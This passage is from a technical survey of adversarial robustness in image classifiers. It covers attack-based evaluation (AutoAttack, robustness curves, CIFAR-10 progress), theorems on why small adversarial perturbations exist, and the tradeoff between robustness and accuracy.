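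The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The network by Mądry and colleagues was still 47% accurate on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to about 8/255, close to what they had claimed. A related method was 15% accurate under perturbations of up to half that size.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues made such attacks the expected test, but they proved difficult to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the original papers had tried to use adaptive attacks.

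The same mistakes still occur. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) re-examined a 2025 defence that classifies images using the internal features of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The defence adds random noise when it classifies, and its robust accuracy fell substantially when they averaged the gradient over that noise.

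Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their scores are hard to compare because each defence is tested differently. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square, searches at random without using gradients. Robey lists 100 iterations with five restarts as a typical configuration.

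The two PGD versions maximise different losses. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Softmax saturation doesn't affect this ratio. In the cat example, it is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes it 300 divided by 400, which is still 0.75, so the scaling doesn't change the ratio's gradient either.

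RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests them with AutoAttack. It excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes more resources. For the defences RobustBench admits, a good AutoAttack score is strong evidence of robustness, but it doesn't rule out an error that all four of AutoAttack's attacks miss.

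### Why scores can only fall

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack finds an error near 30 of those 90. The robust accuracy is then at most 60%. A second attack may find errors near some of the remaining 60 images, but it can't undo the 30 already found, so more testing can only lower this upper bound. Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general. No known method is therefore fast enough for large networks in the worst case.

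A score at one budget can also hide a steep drop just beyond it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and tested each version using 20-step PGD with three restarts. Budgets are in l-infinity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
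| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

A test at 0.1 alone would rate the two adversarially trained networks as nearly equal.

A robustness curve avoids this problem by plotting robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack can produce the whole curve without a separate test for each budget, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds that budget.

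Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built sets of minimum-norm attacks for this purpose. They collected 30 adversarially trained networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and tested each on 1,000 images. They used 17 of the networks to choose which attacks to include and how much computation to give each, repeatedly adding the attack that lowered the curves most relative to the computation it required. They then compared the resulting sets with AutoAttack on the other 13.

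Over the whole curve, their largest set of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for l1 (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 for l2 and on 10 for l-infinity. At the standard l2 budgets, it lowered the scores by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. At the standard l-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points. The l-infinity result is reassuring for the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark, since a large collection of newer attacks found almost nothing there that AutoAttack had missed.

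Rankings were less stable than scores. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places. The choice of norm mattered even more. One network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against l-infinity perturbations, scored 66.5% under AutoAttack at the standard l-infinity budget but 9.1% at the standard l1 budget. Two networks trained against changes to a small number of pixels scored 0% against l-infinity perturbations.

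Scionis and colleagues also proposed ranking defences by the area under the whole curve. For l-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10, this puts the Gowal network first, ahead of one by Cui and colleagues that scores higher at 8/255 (67.8%). But the area includes budgets large enough to change what a picture shows, where a network can get credit for an answer that has become wrong. The curve is more informative than a single number, but its results at large budgets mean little unless someone checks that the original labels are still correct.

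### Progress on CIFAR-10

The best-known record of progress is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives this figure for Mądry and colleagues and for three later papers listed on RobustBench: *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024). Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy with their own attacks, while the other three figures come from AutoAttack.

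| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87% | 46% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 89% | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93% | 71% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94% | 74% |

Robust accuracy rose by 20 points in the first four years and by 8 in the next three. Clean accuracy is now close to the 94.78% of the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, so robust networks now lose little clean accuracy on this dataset. The 2024 network still makes an error within the perturbation budget for at least a quarter of the test images.

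Much of the gain since 2021 came from more training data. The current recipe, as Huang and colleagues describe it, uses a diffusion model to generate up to 50 million extra images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. It attacks each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and uses a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean and attacked images. The extra images reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines during training while the training loss keeps falling.

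Bartoldson and colleagues measured how this recipe's robust accuracy changes with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting the results of larger training runs. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, and that getting close to that limit by scale alone is impractical.

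They also showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. If so, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, but the 2024 network is still about 16 points below people. These estimates of the ceiling are imprecise, since they come from an extrapolation and a small study, but both are well above current scores.

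Newer work mostly refines the same method. Huang and colleagues used the diffusion model again, training the classifier to match its internal features for an attacked image to the diffusion model's features for the original. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The diffusion features alone resisted only small perturbations, so the classifier still needed adversarial training.

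### What an attack's success says about noise

Safety engineers often use attacks to test systems that nobody is likely to attack, such as a camera with a noisy sensor. They treat an attack's success as a cautious estimate of the risk from noise. Rossolini (2026) tested this estimate in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* and found that even 700,000 random perturbations per image exposed far fewer errors than an attack did, except when large perturbations were allowed. Random noise rarely points in the directions that attacks exploit.

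Rossolini's method tests perturbations between random noise and an attack. It draws random noise with a variance of one per pixel value, adds a shift of length κ (kappa) in the direction the attack found, and rescales the result to the attack's size. It repeats this 256 times per image and records the share of perturbations that cause an error. The result is pure noise when κ is zero and reproduces the attack when κ is very large. Rossolini mainly sets κ to the fourth root of the number of pixel values, or about 20 for ImageNet. The noise typically has a length of 388, so a shift of 20 tilts it only slightly towards the attack.

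The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images and four pretrained networks. Rossolini also designed an attack that averages gradients over noisy directions, so that it favours broad regions of error. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet-50, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

| Attack | Images fooled | Errors among noisy perturbations leaning towards the attack |
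|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| Rossolini's attack | 99.5% | 17.8% |

PGD fooled the most images, but the errors it found were the most isolated. The older one-step attack fooled fewer images but pointed to broader regions of error. The other three networks showed the same pattern.

A high attack success rate therefore proves that errors exist but gives little indication of how often noise would cause them. Their existence matters for security because an attacker will search for them, while the share of perturbations that cause errors is more relevant to a noisy camera. The network's confidence was also a better guide to which images were at risk from noise than to which were at risk from attack. With κ at 5, the high-risk images were mostly ones on which the network already had low confidence, whereas at 50 they included many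 high-confidence images.

Durgule recorded every step of PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly labelled images per network. The average loss rose along nearly the same curve for both adversarially trained networks, and their final losses were within 0.052 of each other. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two networks' robust accuracies differ by 60 points at a perturbation budget of 0.2. But the published curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising.

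The result for gradient directions is more convincing. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. The network with the less steady gradients was more robust at both budgets. Steady gradients are therefore not a sign of a robust network, at least for this small architecture and dataset.

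### What a sound evaluation must include

A tester's first task is to find out whether the attack is working. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest hidden gradients:

- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the network beats one with full access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses;
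- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these should happen with a working attack, because in each case the attack that did worse had more information or more freedom. Another check is to record the step at which each image first fails, as Durgule did. If images are still changing label in the last few steps, the attack needs to run longer.

Passing these checks doesn't make a standard set of attacks sufficient. The tester also needs an adaptive attack on whatever is new in the defence, and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues say their minimum-norm sets can't reliably test a defence that hides its gradients, because the sets contain only gradient attacks with full access to the network.

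Reports should give clean accuracy, a curve of accuracy against perturbation size for each norm that matters to the application, and the number of attack steps and restarts. If the concern is noise, they should also estimate the risk from noise directly.

Comparing two defences takes care because both curves are upper bounds. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after a quick test already lies below an established defence's curve after a full test. More attacks can only lower the new curve, so it can't rise to the current established curve. But a better attack might lower the established curve too, so the rule shows which defence does better against known attacks but can't prove which is more robust.

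Finally, someone has to inspect the altered images, because near the predicted accuracy ceiling on CIFAR-10, people would also change the label of some images that are counted as the network's errors.

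## From 2018: proofs that small adversarial perturbations must exist, and their limits

By 2018, stronger attacks had broken most published defences, and several groups asked whether any classifier could avoid small adversarial perturbations. Their proofs use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and apply to every classifier, whatever its design or training, but they need assumptions about the data that real images may not meet. Other proofs make assumptions about the network instead.

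### How a set grows in high dimensions

The ε-expansion of a set consists of the set and every point within a distance ε of it. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, expanding the northern hemisphere by 0.05 adds a narrow band south of the equator, and the enlarged set covers 52.5% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a hemisphere expanded by the same distance covers at least 98.7%.

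The difference arises because nearly every point is within a few hundredths of the equator. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so when there are 3,072 of them, each is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018.

An isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which shapes have the least boundary for their size) guarantees that any set covering at least half of the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere does. This is useful because the region where a classifier answers "cat" can have any shape. If that region covers at most half of the sphere, everything outside it covers at least half, so nearly every point on the sphere is within a short distance of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. This effect is called concentration of measure, and it also occurs in high-dimensional cubes and normal distributions.

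### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a problem in which every data point's true label is certain. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They used the error-region definition, so an adversarial example is a nearby point on the same sphere that the classifier gets wrong.

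A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. But a version of PGD that stays on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem links the error rate to this distance. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

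Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest from the other points gathers them all in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit.

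On the spheres, even a tiny error rate puts an error near almost every point. The theorem does not rule out a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the three designs can make none. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which separates the spheres perfectly if it fits between them along all 500 axes. With unlimited training data, the network learned such an ellipsoid. With 1 million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid was too long or too short along 325 axes.

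Ordinary training can also undo a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from an error-free ellipsoid, an attack found errors after 1,000 training steps. The average loss had fallen, but the worst loss had risen.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are typically √2 apart, so they form one dense cluster, while points on the outer sphere are further from everything and stay isolated. A small perturbation barely changes these distances.

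Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar theorem could explain why MNIST classifiers are vulnerable. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but whose average distance from the digits is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. An error rate this size therefore doesn't force errors to be as close to the digits as they are in real networks.

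### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator produces every image from a latent vector, a list of d random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector changes the image only slightly. In the simplest case, the image changes by at most L times as much as the latent vector, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant.

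They used the prediction-change definition and required the altered image to be one that the generator could also produce. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If L is 1 and a typical image is about as long as its latent vector, or √d, such a perturbation has length 2, which is 2% of the image's length when d is 10,000 and 20% when d is 100. The relevant dimension is therefore that of the latent vector, and the number of pixels doesn't enter the formula.

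The theorem also applies to perfect classifiers, because it covers all changes of answer, including correct ones. A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the true label changes, so in this setting most images must be close to a genuine image of another class.

Attackers usually don't restrict themselves to images that the generator could produce. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi showed that this need not help them much. If a classifier replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator could produce and labels that image, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is at least half as large as the smallest one that changes it using only images that the generator could produce.

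The analysis also gives a reason perturbations carry over between networks. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, the guaranteed share of images with a perturbation that changes both answers is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier. For the theorem to apply, each class's share of the images plus δ must be at most half.

### Any classifier that makes errors

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), Saeed Mahloujifar, Dimitrios Diochnos and Mohammad Mahmoody, who also wrote the paper on the three definitions, generalised the argument about errors. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, the theorem uses the error-region definition and covers every imperfect classifier, provided that the data distribution has strong enough concentration of measure. The uniform distribution on the cube is one such distribution.

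An error region usually contains much less than half of the data, so the argument has two steps. The first expands the region to half of the data, and the second expands it from there to nearly all of the data. On the cube, expanding any set with at least half of the volume by ε leaves out at most exp(−πε²) of the cube. An error region with 1% of the volume therefore grows to half of the cube within a distance of about 1.21, and expanding it by another 1.21 leaves out at most 1%.

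If CIFAR-sized images were spread evenly over their cube and a classifier got 1% of them wrong, at least 99% of them would lie within a distance of 2.42 of a misclassified image. That is about a ninth of the typical distance between two random points. The 2.42 does not depend on the number of pixels, so the average change per pixel shrinks as images get larger.

### Any division of the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors. They placed images in the cube of all possible pixel values and let the classifier divide the cube among its labels in any way. They counted an adversarial example whenever the perturbed image gets a label other than the original's class, which is the corrupted-instance definition. The theorem concerns a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is either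 misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

U is the largest density of the class. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube, and at least 1,000 if it fits into a thousandth of the cube's volume. The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a misprint.

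The proof has three steps.

1. Everything outside the region labelled "cat" covers at least half of the cube, so its ε-expansion misses at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
2. A cat picture is safe only if it is in the part that this expansion misses. Anywhere else, it is either misclassified or within ε of another label.
3. The probability that a cat picture is in the safe part is at most the volume of that part times the largest density U.

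With U = 1 and ε = 1, the exponential is 0.0432, and dividing it by 2π gives 0.0069, so the probability is at least 0.993. No certificate could therefore guarantee correct answers within a radius of 1 for more than 0.7% of the images in such a class. For images of CIFAR-10's size, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each one by 4.6 brightness steps.

But an evenly spread class consists almost entirely of static. Suppose instead that every image in the class is in a smaller cube with sides of length 1/2. In 3,072 dimensions, that cube has a volume of 2⁻³⁰⁷², so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound is then negative, and so gives no guarantee, until πε² + ln(2πε) exceeds 3,072 · ln 2, or about 2,129. This requires an ε of about 26. Two random points in the full cube are typically 22.6 apart, so a perturbation that large could replace the picture with an unrelated one.

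In the l-infinity norm, the same formula gives no guarantee at the usual budget of 8/255, even for an evenly spread class. This is because a classifier could base its answer only on whether a single pixel value is above 1/2. Changing every value by up to 8/255 would then flip the answer only when that one value is already within 8/255 of 1/2, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread images.

The guarantee is stronger for an attacker who may change a few values by any amount. Changing at most k of the n values is enough with probability at least 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). With U = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 values is enough for at least 99% of images.

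Shafahi and colleagues argued that high dimension alone does not make images vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and proved that the unavoidable l2 perturbation grows by a factor of b. The unavoidable change per pixel therefore stays the same, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has nearly as many values per image (3,072 against 3,136). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed at least part of this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class over more of the cube and so lowers U.

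### Classes that occupy very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed the exception into a theory in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' account of the results, a class is localised if nearly all of its probability is in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The cube with sides of 1/2 is such a set. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and that one does exist if the classes are localised and far enough apart.

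For example, suppose "dark" images have random pixel values between 0 and 1/2, and "bright" images have random values between 1/2 and 1. With 3,072 values per image, nearly every dark image has an average brightness close to 0.25, and nearly every bright image has one close to 0.75. A linear classifier can separate the classes by checking whether the average is above 1/2. Nearly every image is then at an l2 distance of about 13.9 from the decision boundary. In the l-infinity norm, an attacker would have to change at least one value by about 64 brightness steps. The high dimension doesn't make this classifier vulnerable, because the two classes differ in every pixel and the differences add up.

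Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) studied whether real images are like this, using three datasets that they shrank to several resolutions so that the content stayed the same while the number of dimensions changed. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

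To measure localisation, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the class's principal components (the direction in which its images vary most, then next most, and so on). If the box has a volume of exp(−λn) in n dimensions, λ is the localisation rate. The geometric mean of the box's sides is 0.45 at a rate of 0.80 and 0.05 at a rate of 2.91.

They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training methods or defences, four resolutions (all square) and the three datasets. For each network, they used a gradient attack to estimate the smallest mean squared change per value that makes it misclassify 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For each resolution, the table gives the average localisation rate of the classes and, for the most robust network, the square root of this change.

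| Dataset | Localisation rate, 32 pixels wide | Localisation rate, 96 pixels wide | Change per value, 64 pixels wide | Change per value, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 |

Classes became more localised as the resolution rose, which should make robust classifiers easier to find. But the attacks needed smaller changes per pixel.

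With classes this localised, Shafahi's bound gives no guarantee at realistic perturbation sizes. It becomes positive only when the mean squared change reaches roughly λ/π. Even for the least localised class in the study, this threshold is about 0.21, which is larger than the mean squared difference of 0.17 between two random points in the cube. The attacks on the most robust networks needed less than 0.0007.

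The localisation rates are rough. Measuring the box requires more images than dimensions, so the researchers made 36 to 100 altered copies of each original to get at least 30,000 images per class. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class. Images at 96 by 96 pixels have nine times as many dimensions as those at 32 by 32, but the number of copies is the same, so the box may look too thin at the higher resolution, which could explain part of the rise in the localisation rate. The bound wouldn't apply to the attacks even without that rise, because the lowest rate in the study is about 300 times too high. A high localisation rate doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because nobody has measured whether the classes are far enough apart.

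Whether attacks become easier on larger images depends on how one measures the perturbation. When images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 22 for ResynthDB. But the total l2 length of the perturbation rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.65, because there were 39 times as many values to change. This increase lies between the constant l2 length in the theorems for evenly spread data and the factor of 6.25 that would result if the change per pixel stayed the same, as it does for the digits enlarged by repeating pixels. A robustness result on small images is therefore weak evidence about the same method on large ones.

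Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. They proved that for evenly spread data, reaching a label that covers a share V of the cube takes an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). For a label covering a thousandth of the cube, this is about 1.5. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed 2 to 4 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones, averaged over target labels. This ratio fell as resolution increased for VegSeed and Food-30, but not consistently for ResynthDB.

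The proofs left open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry, the distribution of real data or the networks. Since the theorems about geometry don't apply at these perturbation sizes, the networks are worth studying more closely.

### Random networks

Other proofs assume almost nothing about the data but assume that the network's weights are random. Networks start training with random weights, so these theorems describe a network before it has learned anything. They define an adversarial example as a nearby input with a different output, regardless of the true label.

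Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham began this line of work in 2020 with fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer and a ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero. If such a network has a fixed number of layers and each layer is narrower than the one before, it has an adversarial perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-sized image, 1/√d is 1.8%. Papers from 2021 and 2023 relaxed and then removed the condition on the widths.

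Image classifiers are more often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Sharing weights makes the proof harder because the network has far fewer independent random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that small perturbations exist in these networks too, but its upper bound on their size is larger than the best possible, and it gave no method for finding them.

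*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) closed both gaps. The network classifies each image into one of two classes by the sign of its output. The image can be any fixed one with values between −1 and 1, and the weights are drawn from normal distributions, a standard way to initialize a network before training. With a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign. This bound depends on the number of layers and the type of unit but not on the size of the image. If most values in the image are well away from zero, the step is therefore about a constant times 1/√d of the image's length.

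The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability.

1. The output for the original image is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at the original image has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C of the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Suppose the output is positive. The gradient is at least 2C/3 long throughout this region, so following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output becomes negative. A more detailed argument shows that a single straight step also works.

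Most of the technical work is showing that a random convolutional layer cannot stretch any input by more than a constant factor. Daniely and Mehalel split the layer's inputs into frequencies, as in Fourier analysis. The layer acts on each frequency through a small matrix, and they used standard tools to bound how much that matrix can stretch its input.

The third fact gives the linear account a rigorous basis for these networks. Near a given image, a random network is close enough to linear that a single gradient step produces an adversarial perturbation. No method could find a much smaller one in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length.

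The theorem assumes smooth units and a fixed number of layers that don't widen much. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it. A more important limit is that the theorem is about most random weights, and training changes the weights. Adversarially trained networks resist much larger perturbations than ordinary ones do, so the theorem can't establish how vulnerable trained networks must be.

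### Directions that the data don't use

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a theorem about trained networks. They compared the ambient dimension (the number of input values) with the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways the data vary locally). CIFAR-10 has an ambient dimension of 3,072, and estimates of its intrinsic dimension from three methods are 9, 28 and 32. These intrinsic estimates describe the data, while the regions that a network labels with confidence can have a much higher dimension.

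Ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to changes in directions that the training data don't use. Suppose the training images all have zero component in some direction, meaning that a certain weighted sum of their pixel values is always zero. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to the first layer's weights, so the weights' component in that direction keeps its random starting value. An attacker can exploit this by perturbing an image in that direction. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer ReLU networks have adversarial perturbations of this kind when the data lie in a flat subspace.

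Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting values can't be the whole explanation, because the learned part of the weights keeps growing during training until the leftover part is negligible by comparison. They therefore analysed two-layer ReLU networks that have converged under ordinary training. In their model, the data form clusters that vary in only d directions, but each cluster also has a small random offset in the full space.

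The trained weights are weighted sums of the training images, so they contain these offsets. Every image in a cluster shares the same offset, apart from a little noise, so the offset contributes a nearly constant amount to the network's output and doesn't cause errors on ordinary data. An attacker can change this contribution by moving the image in the unused directions. Haldar and colleagues proved that the network is vulnerable to such perturbations even though it labels ordinary data correctly with high probability. As the gap between the two dimensions grows, the l-infinity size of the perturbation shrinks towards zero, while its l2 size levels off. The mechanism resembles boundary tilting, because training tilts the boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary.

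Their experiments varied the gap in two ways. First, they added a grey border to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images. The border adds dimensions but no information, and networks trained on images with wider borders were more vulnerable. Then they trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels square. The ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks were about 99% accurate at every resolution, but they were more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks at higher resolutions.

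The border experiment is good evidence that training causes the vulnerability. A classifier could ignore the border and be as robust as one trained on the original digits, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a classifier. The theorem also suggests why adversarial training helps. Perturbed training images vary in every direction, so no direction is left unused. Filling a space with thousands of dimensions takes many images, which may be one reason adversarial training needs so much data.

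The mathematics covers only two-layer networks and clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, so it doesn't prove anything about a deep network trained on photographs. But it describes a mechanism that ordinary training can produce, and the resolution results fit both this mechanism and the 2026 measurements.

### What human vision implies

A theorem about every classifier also applies to people, because their answers divide the cube of possible images into labeled regions just as a network's do. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi concluded from their result that if a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector produced natural images, small perturbations would change people's answers too. So if people are robust to small perturbations, no such generator can describe natural images. The bound for the cube similarly implies that people could not be robust to perturbations of length 1 if "cat"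 pictures were spread evenly over the cube.

Everyday evidence suggests that human vision is robust, since the perturbations that reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero rarely change what a person sees. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence against networks, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and search for its worst perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that perturbations within the usual budget sometimes change how people classify images, using images that had fooled their best network.

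Human vision has less bearing on the theorems that start from an error region. When people's answers define the true labels, people make no errors, so these theorems do not apply to them. The theorems would still apply to an imperfect network if natural images had strong enough concentration of measure. Gilmer and colleagues' hypothetical error set is evidence against such strong concentration for MNIST, where real classifiers have errors much closer to the data than their error rates require.

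Therefore, no theorem so far shows that an image classifier must fail on perturbations too small to change people's answers. Testers can treat such failures as shortcomings of the classifier or its training.

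## From 2018: fragile features and the price of robustness in accuracy and data

The existence proofs did not explain why ordinary training produces such vulnerable networks. From 2018, an MIT group that included Mądry investigated whether the cause was that training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one too faint for people to see and easy for an attacker to reverse. If such patterns help on new images, a network that ignores them may lose accuracy, and a network that has to distinguish them from more robust patterns may need more data.

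### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

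Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if noise shifts it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label, so it gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

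An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. The mean of their average is then −0.03y, and its accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature moves by at most 0.06 from +1 or −1, so its sign stays the same. As in the linear account, many tiny changes add up, but here the classifier is sensitive to them because the weak features help predict the label.

The conflict affects every classifier for this problem. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 0.95. At that value of p, a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%.

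To see why, consider the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths. The attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95% of inputs, which makes them statistically identical to inputs from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of these too, but they now indicate the wrong class. It still classifies at most a fifth of these inputs correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

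More training data can't remove this conflict, because it is a property of the distribution. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a common type of linear classifier, with slightly larger weak features (an η of at least 0.04 in this example). Ordinary training gives this classifier more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives it 95% on both, for any budget below 1.

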